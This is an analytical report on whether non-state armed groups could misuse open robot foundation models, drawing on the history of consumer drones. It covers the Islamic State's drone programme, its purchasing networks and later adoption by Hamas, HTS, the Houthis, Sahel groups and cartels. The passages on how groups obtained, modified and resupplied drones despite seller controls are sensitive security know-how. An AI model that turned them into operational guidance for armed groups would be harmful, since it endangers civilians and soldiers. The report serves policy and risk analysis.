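# Open robot foundation models and misuse by non-state actors: what the history of consumer drones shows

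## What are open robot foundation models, and why might armed groups matter to them?

A robot foundation model is a large AI model trained on data from many robots and tasks, which engineers can then adapt to new machines and jobs. The idea comes from language and image software. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, describe a foundation model as a reusable base that developers start from instead of training a new system for every purpose. In classical robot control, engineers write a mathematical model of the machine and program its movements from that. This works well in an orderly factory but adapts badly to anything else.

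The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. For example, if someone types "put the cups in the sink" to a household robot arm with a camera, the model turns the sentence and the video into a stream of small arm movements. If the arm or the kitchen differs too much from the training data, the owner can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on recorded examples of the job. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

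### What "open" covers

A robotics project can give away its paper, code, training data, hardware designs, and model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned in training. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that covers the full range. It is a free software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. The library comes with downloadable models and a common format for recordings of robots at work. By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in that format. The library also supports robot arms with public parts lists, the cheapest costing about €225.

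Most releases are less complete. Physical Intelligence published the code and weights of π0, an earlier model that could fold laundry and clear a table, so that anyone could try fine-tuning it for their own robot. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the information page for the downloadable version of the later π0.5, lists parts of the original work that Physical Intelligence did not release. These include the component that predicts the next smaller step of a long chore, so the downloadable model is not quite the system that cleaned those kitchens.

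For this reason, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti and the arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin treat openness as a continuum in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). They place several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including staged release and access for vetted researchers only.

In arguments about misuse, though, the weights matter most. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls a model open if its weights are widely available, whether or not the developer also shares code or data. Here, "open weights" likewise means that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, whatever its licence says. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off customers, but once the weights are released, it normally cannot see what users do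 or recall the copies. Restricting who may download the weights does not work well either. Meta intended its LLaMA 1 language model for approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon circulated widely. The remaining barrier is that users need computing power and enough expertise to make the model work.

### Which actors, and what they have done so far

In this report, a non-state actor is an armed group, criminal organisation, small cell or lone attacker that is not part of a government. These actors differ so much that there is no single answer to whether terrorists could use open robot foundation models.

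A group that holds territory has more room to fail than most others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that terrorist groups seldom innovate because experiments use up scarce resources and expose members to intelligence services. Those pressures ease for a group that runs a city. It can keep workshops open and train people for months, as the Islamic State did with its drones.

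A group whose state sponsor supplies finished weapons has less use for free software. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran backs, has drones and precision-guided munitions. Criminal organisations have money to hire people, and CSIS, writing about fraud, rates the sophisticated ones above terrorist groups in technical expertise and discipline. Criminal organisations also seek profit, so they have little interest in a tool that earns less than it costs.

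Small cells have only a few people, their own savings and the weeks they can go unnoticed. A lone attacker has no one to share the work with. Untrained individuals often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and better software does not fix most of these problems.

Even a model for clearing tables may matter to people who study political violence. Righetti and Boulanin argue that open models are becoming more "misuse-ready" because they are more general across robot bodies and sensors, and so need less engineering before someone can use them to do harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ability to follow free-form instructions, which is the main appeal of these machines, also creates more opportunities for abuse. A robot that complies with a harmful request can cause damage or injury, whereas the immediate result from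 a chatbot is text.

However, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS, because they are cheap and dependable. For attackers to choose a new tool, it has to be better than these weapons or at least do something they cannot.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known attack in which a non-state actor used an open robot foundation model. The nearest reports concern something else:

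- Researchers believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, used AI to help it modify drones, according to the news report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. That would be AI as an adviser to the people doing the work, and nothing in the account points to a model steering a machine.
- Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a study by an analyst named Juelich of how terrorists have used the most advanced AI to date. Juelich concluded that the help may so far be confined to planning attacks and troubleshooting.
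- AI has driven ground robots in combat, but for a state. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports on a mission that the manufacturer presents as the first of its kind in the world.

This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because security agencies often don't disclose how a suspect used AI, and new tools reach militants late. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and fellow researchers at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media; three years later, its adoption was well under way. Fishman, who later ran Facebook's work against terrorist and criminal organisations, thinks attacks with AI-guided weapons will probably come within the next few years, most likely carried by drones. He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms, an interest he declares in the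 article. He and the think tank both expect armed groups to adopt technology that is already cheap and common, and they differ mainly over how soon that will include AI that can guide a machine.

### Marginal risk

No attack is on record, so the argument has to be about marginal risk, the usual term for the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do by other means. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea because they thought that people on both sides were not addressing each other's arguments. For example, one study might find that an open language model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens, and another might find that the same facts are on the internet. Both findings can be right, but only the second helps show what the model adds.

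Their framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make things worse, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and lists the assumptions and uncertainties.

The answers vary widely between misuses. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. AI has advanced a long way since, so that judgment is best read as an example of the method. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let unskilled users make pictures of a specific person on an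 ordinary laptop.

They surveyed seven types of misuse, none involving robots: biosecurity, cybersecurity, voice-cloning scams, spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for one particular victim), disinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In each, the model produces text, code, sound or pictures. Six of the seven studies they checked left out part of the analysis, even though these misuses had been studied more than those of robots. Two years later Righetti and Boulanin wrote that, to their knowledge, little had been said publicly about the misuse risks of openness in robotics.

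The framework still applies, but its results depend heavily on what the robot model is compared with. A robot model adds a lot of risk compared with having no machine at all, but it may add very little compared with a person steering the same machine by remote control and a video link. An estimate without a stated baseline is therefore nearly useless. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot settle by itself whether a developer should publish a model.

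### Four questions for any control

Marginal risk measures what a release adds. Anyone who proposes a restriction needs the reverse, an estimate of what the restriction would take away. For a control on a product, a part or a model, four questions get most of the way there:

1. Did the control touch what the group really used?
2. Could the group have substituted something else, such as another product, supplier or method?
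3. How much time or money would the switch have cost it?
4. What would the control have cost everyone else?

An invented case shows how they work. Someone in a small town keeps drilling holes in the park benches at night. To help, the hardware shop stops selling Brand A cordless drills.

The park keeper has found a Brand A battery under a bench, so a ban on selling Brand A drills targets the right tool, but it achieves next to nothing. It has no effect if the driller already owns one. A driller who still needs a drill can buy Brand B from the same shop, or a hand drill from a flea market that makes the same hole. Switching takes perhaps £15 and a Saturday morning. The shop used to sell 200 Brand A drills a year, 199 of them to people putting up shelves. Those people now pay more, or find that their old batteries fit nothing in the shop.

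The verdict would change if the facts were different. If only Brand A could get through the hardwood, and the nearest alternative cost £900, the driller might well give up, though some of the shelf-builders would too. The effect of a delay also depends on the driller's plans. A week wouldn't matter to someone who plans to go on drilling for years, but it would work as well as a ban against someone who only wanted to spoil the benches before Sunday's concert. Similarly, a group that holds territory would barely notice a month's delay, but the same delay could end a lone attacker's plan.

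The four questions test only whether a control denies someone a capability. Controls that help investigators trace or deter people need to be assessed separately. For example, if the shop had gone on selling the drill but kept a list of buyers, the list would not have prevented any holes, but it might have helped the keeper find who drilled them.

### Why consumer drones are the precedent

There are not yet any cases involving robot foundation models that could help answer these questions, but there are cases involving consumer drones. These are also robots that companies and hobbyists developed for harmless purposes and sold or shared freely, and open software was involved from early on. Righetti and Boulanin note that armed groups such as the Islamic State have for almost a decade been misusing commercial drones together with open-source control programs.

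The record is also large. ACLED, which collects data on political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in at least one attack in the five years to 2025. They range from insurgents and militias to gangs and cartels, and 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025. With that many adopters, researchers can compare rich groups with poor ones and early adopters with late ones. They can also judge how well controls worked, because manufacturers and governments tried to stop the spread while it was happening.

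The comparison with consumer drones is imperfect for two main reasons. A consumer drone could fly on the day it came out of the box, whereas a downloaded model does nothing until somebody fits it to a machine and gets the two working together, which suggests that models will spread more slowly. But drones have to be made, shipped and sold, and a government or company can intervene at each stage. A model is a file that can be copied almost for free, which suggests that models will spread faster and that there will be fewer places to stop them. The drone record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly robot models might reach armed groups, but a much better guide to how such groups choose a technology, where they get it and what they do when a supplier cuts them off.

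## How did the Islamic State build a drone programme from consumer products?

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that declared a caliphate in Syria and Iraq in June 2014, was bombing its enemies from small drones within three years. Unlike Hezbollah and Hamas, which had developed their drones with help from Iran, it had no state sponsor and started with aircraft that hobbyists buy online. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) gives the fullest account of how it did this. Rassler, a terrorism researcher at the US military academy at West Point, worked from court records, press reports and the findings of weapons investigators.

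### From filming to bombing

The group's interest in drones goes back to 2013, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It tested several kinds of hobby aircraft to find the most useful, then formed a drone unit. In August 2014 it released aerial footage that it had shot before storming Tabqa air base in Syria. For the next two years it used drones mostly to film battles for propaganda, scout positions and let commanders watch their own attacks.

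In March 2016, a few days after a drone flew over a US base in Iraq, accurate artillery fire killed an American marine. *Étude comparative de l'usage des drones par des groupes armés non étatiques* (Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault, 2023), a comparison of five armed groups in the Middle East, says the drone may have helped to find the target. A month later, the Iraqi defence ministry reported that the Islamic State's drone fleet was growing in size and sophistication. It released photographs of a sergeant holding a Phantom 3, made by the Chinese company DJI, that he had reportedly brought down. *Islamic State Ups the Size and Sophistication of Its Drone Fleet* (Dillow, 2016) notes that anyone could buy this model for less than $1,000.

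The group first killed people directly with a drone in October 2016, when Kurdish fighters in Iraq brought down what looked like an ordinary surveillance drone and a bomb hidden inside it killed two of them as they examined it. This method works only until soldiers learn to leave fallen drones alone. On 24 January 2017, the group released a propaganda video with nearly a dozen scenes of drones dropping small munitions on people and vehicles. The video omitted the misses and the drones that Iraqi and American forces had shot down.

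The campaign peaked in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, later described a day early that year when the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. There were 70 drones in the air over 24 hours, 12 of them overhead at once, and the troops could respond only with small arms. Another American general, Michael Lundy, spoke of "almost swarm-level capability in a couple of cases".

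Rassler thought it likely that a team of people had steered the drones in this "swarm" by remote control, and knew of no case in which the group had removed the human controller. If so, flying 12 drones at once required roughly 12 trained and equipped pilots. Thomas was also describing an exceptional day. A coalition representative said that in January 2017 its forces were seeing about one Islamic State drone a day.

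Estimates of the number of attacks differ widely. Rassler puts the peak at between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month, based on articles from February 2017. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault searched newspapers in five languages, along with propaganda and official reports. They found 338 reported uses between the end of September 2016 and February 2018, of which 262 were attacks, or about 16 a month. The estimates differ partly because Rassler's describes the worst weeks, while theirs covers more than 16 months. Their count is also probably too low, since many flights over a battlefield never appear in a newspaper.

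The drones had a modest military effect. Officials believed the bombs had killed more than a dozen people, though they injured many more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault conclude that the drones did little to stop the coalition's advance. In a separate chapter, *The Islamic State Drone Program*, they argue that the group's real innovation was to use drones for propaganda.

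The decline was quick, with only seven sightings reported in September 2017. Over the summer, American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and had killed eight commanders whom the US military held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The group had also lost Mosul, its opponents were bringing in more equipment against drones, and DJI had added no-fly zones over parts of Iraq and Syria to its software in late February. Because these causes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault found only nine attacks between July 2018 and October 2021, and none after that.

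### The committee and its forms

The best evidence of how the programme worked internally is a set of 21 documents. Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi military unit, obtained them from a building near Mosul University that the Islamic State had used. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), the West Point institute where Rassler works, published and analysed them. They consist of 11 equipment lists or purchase requests, six receipts or purchase forms, two reports on drone flights and two letters of permission. All appear to date from 2015. The institute believes they are genuine but warns they are probably a very small part of what the group wrote about its drones.

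The flight reports are printed four-page forms. The operator filled in the type of mission, the people involved, the place and the route, then worked through checklists for the aircraft and the tool case. The last page had space to record whether the mission had succeeded and to add notes. Two of the six mission types on the form were attacks, so the group was planning armed flights about a year before it killed anyone with a drone. The two completed forms come from different Iraqi provinces, and both record training flights.

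Both forms carry the heading of the same brigade, which answered to the Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, the group's central body for weapons production. In October 2015 a provincial governor wrote to this committee asking it to give the local drone unit whatever it needed, which suggests that local units depended on the centre for equipment.

By March 2017 the group was running at least four drone centres in the Syrian city of Raqqa, according to research that Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault summarise. One trained operators, another modified commercial drones, a third armed them and a fourth stored them. A single command distributed the drones to front-line units. These units did not need anyone who understood electronics, because the drones arrived ready to use, and a unit that lost one could ask for another.

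It is less certain how tightly the committee controlled all this. Rassler supports his account of mass production with evidence about other weapons. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces arms found in war zones, visited workshops in Mosul that made rockets and mortars. It found that they worked to specifications from a central authority, reported their output regularly and had inspectors approve the results. The group probably ran its drone programme in a similar way, but this evidence does not prove that it inspected its drones. The drones also varied in design and sophistication between regions, which suggests that skill was unevenly spread and that the central standards did not reach everywhere.

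The Islamic State could not have built its drone programme without territory. When it took cities and military bases, it gained factories, machinery and explosives that it did not have to buy. It also gained room to practise, since much of the land was largely uncontested, as the Combating Terrorism Center noted in 2025.

The evidence on how skilled the programme's members were is mixed. Former fighters have described special training for drone operations and said that the group recruited foreigners with relevant experience. Two Bangladeshis appear in the 21 documents, although the Combating Terrorism Center had found only three people from Bangladesh in more than 4,500 records of foreign recruits. This may be a coincidence, or the group may have been assigning people by skill. It also used channels on the messaging service Telegram to ask engineers and scientists for remote help. But GNET,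 a research network on extremism and technology, describes the early work as largely improvised, with no consistent teaching material.

These accounts are consistent if most of the teaching happened in person. Flying under fire and repairing a damaged aircraft are probably examples of what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and find hard to write down. The space for notes on the flight report looks like an attempt to record some of that experience, but a pilot school would have passed on far more of it.

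### The purchasing network

A programme that loses aircraft every day needs a constant supply of new ones. Investigators have uncovered parts of this supply by tracing the buyers' finances and the drones found on the battlefield.

According to Rassler, two Bangladeshi brothers used their technology companies as cover to send funds and equipment to the Islamic State. Siful Haque Sujan and his older brother owned a cluster of small firms with headquarters in Wales and a branch in Dhaka. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan ordered goods from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada, often using invented Western names. Several parcels went straight to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that the Islamic State held.

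The sellers had reasons to be suspicious. On one day in March 2015, a company received 12 orders for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000 in total, all for delivery to Sanliurfa. By then the Islamic State had been in the headlines for months. One seller did cancel an order because of its delivery address, and Turkish officials held another shipment and sent it back. But the purchases seem to have been legal, and no one could see all of them together.

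Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that investigators thought the parts in these early orders were for a project to counter the drones that the United States and others were flying over Syria and Iraq. The orders were therefore probably not the origin of the bombing fleet, though they are often read that way. The network turned to finished commercial drones later.

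The programme survived a serious setback in December 2015, when a drone strike near Raqqa killed Sujan and, within days, police made arrests in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States. The American case concerned Mohamed Elshinawy, a Maryland man who had received more than $8,000 from the brothers to carry out an attack. Elshinawy never bought a drone or a drone part, but the prosecutors' evidence against him included a list of the network's orders, so much of what the public knows about this supply chain comes from his case.

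According to Spanish police, the older brother had already moved to Spain, where he opened a new company and kept the same suppliers, contacts and customers. A new firm in Dhaka hired many of the old staff. Police arrested him and 11 people in Bangladesh on 22 September 2017, and Danish police arrested another suspect at about the same time. The bombing campaign had collapsed by then, so these arrests can't explain its decline. The arrests of December 2015 came well before the campaign's peak and did not prevent it. They may have delayed or shrunk the programme, but there is no record of its planned size to compare with what happened.

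Conflict Armament Research used serial numbers to trace nine drones found in the field to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. In several cases, someone had bought the drone in one country and activated it in another before the Islamic State used it in Iraq or Syria. An Indian website sold one of the drones in August 2016. Its owner activated it that November, apparently in the United Kingdom, although software can disguise a user's location. Investigators found it in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards.

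None of these seven retailers was among the nine companies that had sold to the brothers. Rassler suggests that the traced drones may include later purchases by the same network, that the buyers may have changed suppliers to avoid attention, or that several networks may have worked separately. He thinks there were probably other channels, because the known purchases seem too few for the number of flights in 2017. Altogether, investigators had identified at least 16 sellers in at least seven countries but still could not account for the fleet over Mosul.

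No public figure exists for the number of drones the group bought. Files from Mosul indicate that it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The US Department of Defense set up a $700 million programme to find defences against such drones, although it also had other adversaries in mind.

### What it bought, altered, built and downloaded

The Islamic State bought the great majority of its drones and favoured DJI's quadcopters, which have four rotors and can hover. These needed no further work for filming and scouting because DJI had already solved the hard problems, such as keeping the aircraft steady and sending back a clear picture.

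The group altered consumer drones for bombing. Rassler describes the changes as simple, cheap and easy to copy. A drone industry representative told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler could put together" the equipment on the group's lists. The representative was judging only the equipment, and a teenager would still have lacked the explosives and a place to test the result.

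The group also made some aircraft, mainly fixed-wing types, which resemble small aeroplanes and can travel farther. It fitted out some bodies from hobby suppliers and built others from scratch. An investigator who had examined drones from one of its workshops told Popular Science that they were unlike anything sold in shops (*What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*). Production stayed small, and the group kept ordering aircraft from abroad because, according to Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault, that was easier than making them.

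The Mosul documents are slightly misleading here because their surviving purchase lists include fixed-wing bodies but no quadcopters, which did most of the bombing. The omission surprised the researchers. The documents date from before the bombing campaign, and the group may have acquired its quadcopters by another route.

The evidence is thinnest on open-source software. Righetti and Boulanin link the group to open control programs and give one example, "QGround", apparently meaning QGroundControl, free software for planning and monitoring a flight from the ground. They cite two reports for this. One is ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, the English original of Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault's report. Its account of how the Islamic State developed and supplied its fleet covers workshops, training and purchasing, but names no ground-control program.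 The other is SETA's *DAESH’s Drone Strategy*, a 2017 report from a Turkish think tank, whose published summary discusses drone technology only in general terms. Neither Rassler's study nor the analysis of the Mosul documents mentions such software.

The Islamic State may still have used open software, since home-built and hobby aircraft often need separate control software and free programs were easy to find. The route coordinates on the flight report suggest that operators planned some flights in advance, though commercial software can do that too. This evidence does not show that the group depended on open software, and a DJI quadcopter comes with the manufacturer's own. The programme is therefore a weak precedent for open robot models, because it mostly shows what a group can do with cheap finished products rather than with open code.

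### What was scarce

Territory was probably the scarcest input. The programme grew while the group held cities and collapsed as it lost them, but air strikes and new defences came in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show that losing territory caused the collapse. The Islamic State also published propaganda urging supporters elsewhere to attack with drones, and Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault found no evidence that this led to any attacks outside Iraq and Syria. A sympathiser in Europe could buy the same quadcopter more easily than a fighter in Raqqa, so access to aircraft can't have been the obstacle.

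The Islamic State then developed an organisation that could turn individual skill into a routine. Other groups had experimented with drones for years with little success. The Islamic State had a committee that bought equipment in bulk, moved people to where they were useful and replaced what the front line lost. The evidence is good on how the programme was structured but weaker on how well it performed, because well-designed forms don't prove that anyone read the information entered on them.

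Skilled people probably rank third, although they could swap places with organisation. A few engineers could alter many drones, but every drone in the air needed its own operator. Keeping a dozen drones in the air over a battle took pilot schools, which the American air force considered important enough to bomb. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) says that drones are now within reach of nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal, which is true of buying one and perhaps of flying one in calm conditions.

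The supply of finished drones ranks fourth in importance. The group could not have done without it, but any single seller was easy to replace, and the group kept getting drones even after it lost Sujan. Money and software mattered even less, because the programme cost only a few thousand dollars a month and the drones came with usable software.

This ranking applies to a group that wanted to fly drones every day for months. Someone planning a single flight needs no committee or steady supplier, so skill and access to explosives would matter most. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault also warn against treating the Islamic State as the model for other armed groups. Some groups that took up drones later had less land and fewer engineers, but they could copy methods that the Islamic State had needed years to work out.

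## Which groups followed, and how far have they got?

Many armed groups were slow to take up drones, even with the Islamic State's example to copy. In September 2023, JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali, carried out the first recorded drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. That was almost seven years after Islamic State drones first killed people in Iraq. Within another three years, drone attacks had become routine in parts of Mali, Nigeria, Mexico and Colombia.

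### Plateaus and bursts

In 2025, the Combating Terrorism Center tried to explain this uneven pace with punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In its account, the first plateau ran from the 1990s to 2014, when a few groups experimented with drones and mostly failed. The Islamic State's programme was a burst from 2014 to 2018, followed by a second plateau until about 2024, during which other groups copied the programme without going much beyond it. The centre expected the war in Ukraine to set off another burst, since both armies were using commercial drones in huge numbers and anyone could watch.

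The account concerns the most that any group could do, not how many groups were doing it. A gang that flies its first armed quadcopter adds to the number of users but does not raise that maximum. The account is also imprecise, because it has no measure of capability and no threshold for how much change counts as a burst. A fair test is to look for groups that raised the maximum between 2018 and 2024 and examine what changed afterwards.

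### Hamas, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and the Houthis

Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, had been interested in drones since at least 2003, but its efforts went badly for years. Israel broke up a cell that was trying to bring in drone technology in 2005. In 2016, assassins widely believed to be working for Israel's Mossad killed Mohammed Zouari, the Tunisian engineer who had led the drone programme. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones to disable surveillance and communications equipment along the Gaza border before its fighters crossed. It also launched 35 drones that it had built itself and named after Zouari.

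Hamas had Iranian help and its own engineers, yet it opened its most important operation with the same kind of drone that the Islamic State had used. This case mostly fits the plateau, although the planning was new. Ukraine's military intelligence chief at the time suggested that the drone tactics resembled Russia's, hinting at Russian training. But his country was at war with Russia, and Hamas could also have learned the tactics from videos.

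Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, moved further from the Islamic State's methods. It began by copying the Islamic State's bombing from consumer drones, then set up workshops in Idlib, the Syrian province it governed, and formed a specialised drone unit. By autumn 2024 it was also flying FPV drones, small, fast aircraft that hobbyists had developed for racing and that a pilot steers through live video from an onboard camera.

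According to reports from late 2024, Ukrainian intelligence sent HTS about 150 FPV drones and around 20 experienced operators. By March 2024 the Ukrainian military was acquiring at least 50,000 such drones a month, or roughly 150 every two hours. HTS already had workshops and a drone unit, so the operators, who had flown in a war and could teach others, were probably more useful to it than the drones. If the reports are right, the help sped up an existing programme.

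The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, are the clear exception to the second plateau, and the Combating Terrorism Center treats them as one. By 2018 they had a drone with a range that a UN panel put at about 1,500 kilometres, while the drones that armed groups fly in Colombia usually reach 4 to 8 kilometres. Iran gave the Houthis designs, training and technical help, and they bought other components on the world market. A group with a determined sponsor could therefore advance quickly during this period, so the plateau describes groups that lack one.

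The Houthis have since become suppliers themselves. Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that authorities in Puntland, in northern Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones in 2024 that the Houthis had sent to militants there. In early 2026 the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab received weapons, including drones, from the Houthis, according to ADF, the magazine of the US military's Africa Command. A group with a state sponsor can evidently pass some of the benefits on to other groups.

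### The Sahel and Lake Chad

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) has the fullest record of drone incidents involving armed groups in West Africa. It covers 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026.

JNIM was responsible for most of the early drone attacks. Its drone use spread from Mali to Burkina Faso in January 2024. It was flying FPV drones by February 2025 and attacked a military post in Togo that April. Since mid-2025 it has kept up its attacks without showing any new capability, while groups around it have continued to advance. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that JNIM's simpler drones return and can be reused, which suits a group with a limited stock.

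The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali, started later and progressed faster. The coalition it grew out of carried out its first drone strike in July 2024. On 11 March 2026 the FLA launched about 25 drones in two waves at a military camp at Gao airport. No other armed group in the region had attempted a drone attack on that scale, but satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

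Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates around Lake Chad, made its first documented armed drone attack in December 2024. In late October 2025 it used drones in four simultaneous assaults on Nigerian army positions. The army drove the attackers back, and Solano reports that five soldiers and 50 ISWAP fighters were killed. If these figures are even roughly right, ISWAP suffered heavy losses despite using drones.

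Lyammouri and Milnes found that the delay before one group in the region copies another has fallen to as little as two months in some cases, but preparation takes longer. Using Ukrainian training data adjusted for local conditions, they estimate that JNIM needed about three months to prepare its first strike, and that the FLA may have begun preparing for Gao some 20 months in advance. These are model estimates, because nobody outside the groups observed the training, but they explain why a strike that looks sudden may have taken months to prepare.

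ADF reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across all of Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Lyammouri and Milnes count 245 incidents. If both counts were complete, well over 100 of those 245 would have to fall in late 2023 or the first half of 2026. More likely, the two counts use different definitions and sources, so both should be treated with caution.

Casualty figures are less reliable, because drones often accompany fighters on the ground. Solano lists a JNIM assault on the Malian base at Boulikessi among the region's drone attacks and says that it killed more than 100 soldiers, but that is the toll of the whole assault. Sometimes it is unclear whether an armed drone was used at all. When the Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026, some reports described explosives delivered by drone and others only mortars and rocket-propelled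 grenades. Serwat's comment for ACLED, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack* (2026), begins its assessment with "if a drone was used".

### Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia

Mexican cartels had drones before the Islamic State did. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025) reports that the cartels began smuggling with modified commercial drones in 2010 and first used drones as weapons in 2017. In Brazil, gangs were flying contraband into prisons from about 2014, according to Amaya's CNN report, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*.

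The order makes sense for organisations that exist to make money. A drone that carries drugs or watches a patrol helps the business on every flight, whereas an attack helps only if it wins territory or frightens someone into obedience. Ginn and Goodwin expect smuggling and surveillance to remain the main criminal uses, and they note that gangs still employ hitmen. ODNI's *Use of UAS by FTO Designated Mexico Based Cartels*, a notice from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, says several cartels were making hundreds of flights a day in early 2025, mostly to watch border authorities.

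Armed flights are rare by comparison. Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026) analysed public reports of cartel drone attacks for NCITE, a research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Their study, *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, found 221 attacks in five years, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal. Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people. The cartels used armed drones against civilians, community defence forces and rival groups more often than against the police and army.

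Nobody can say with confidence which cartels are ahead, because the researchers could not identify the group in 136 of the 221 cases. Among the rest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has the most, with 42. La Nueva Familia Michoacana has 28, but 15 of its cases happened in a single 72-hour campaign in March 2024, so one short campaign can double a group's annual total. Official confirmation is also slow. KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas, reports that Mexico's army first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed soldiers.

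Colombia started later than Mexico but has overtaken it. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), traces the first use to 2018, when people in Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador, reported that armed groups were watching over coca crops with drones. A year later the military stopped two drones carrying explosives in the same town. Very little followed until 2024, although the same products were in the shops throughout. Attacks then began to multiply, and UNMAS thinks the rise is probably linked to the suspension of a ceasefire that March.

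The Colombian figures show how much depends on who is counting:

| Year | Attacks recorded by the defence ministry | Attacks recorded by ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 61 | 38 |
| 2025 | 333 | 149 |

The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives both the ministry's and ACLED's figures. UNMAS describes the ministry's figures as "effective attacks" on the security forces, which would leave out attacks on civilians and fighting between armed groups. Yet the ministry's total for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's, probably because soldiers report many incidents that never reach the press. Both series rise steeply, so the trend is more reliable than any single number.

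Colombia's military said roughly 400 drone attacks since April 2024 had killed nearly 60 soldiers and police officers and injured close to 300, according to Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report from January. Seven months later, Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* (2026) reported 264 attacks and 15 soldiers killed, presumably for a different period or fewer services. No official count of civilian casualties exists.

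UNMAS attributes a doubling of military casualties to drones, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. This is almost certainly wrong, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so those 464 people must have been hurt or killed in other ways. It is also unclear whether a drone brought down a police helicopter in August 2025. Ginn and Goodwin say one did, but UNMAS says the cause was either a drone or a minefield at the landing site.

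#### Learning from Ukraine

Criminal groups can learn from the war in Ukraine in two ways, and the easier one is to follow it online. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes how combat footage, tactical analysis and technical advice from the war circulate in online communities, where cartel members can study them. It is hard to measure how much they learn this way, because a tactic in Mexico that resembles one used in Ukraine may have come from a video, an instructor or local trial and error.

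*Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (Defense News, July 2025) reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating Mexican and Colombian volunteers in the International Legion, a unit for foreign fighters. Investigators suspected that some had joined to learn to fly FPV drones for criminal organisations. One Mexican had registered in March 2024 with false Salvadoran papers and completed a drone course in Lviv. His instructors became suspicious because he already knew so much, and investigators later found probable links to Mexico's special forces. At least three former members of the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement, had also joined the legion with forged documents.

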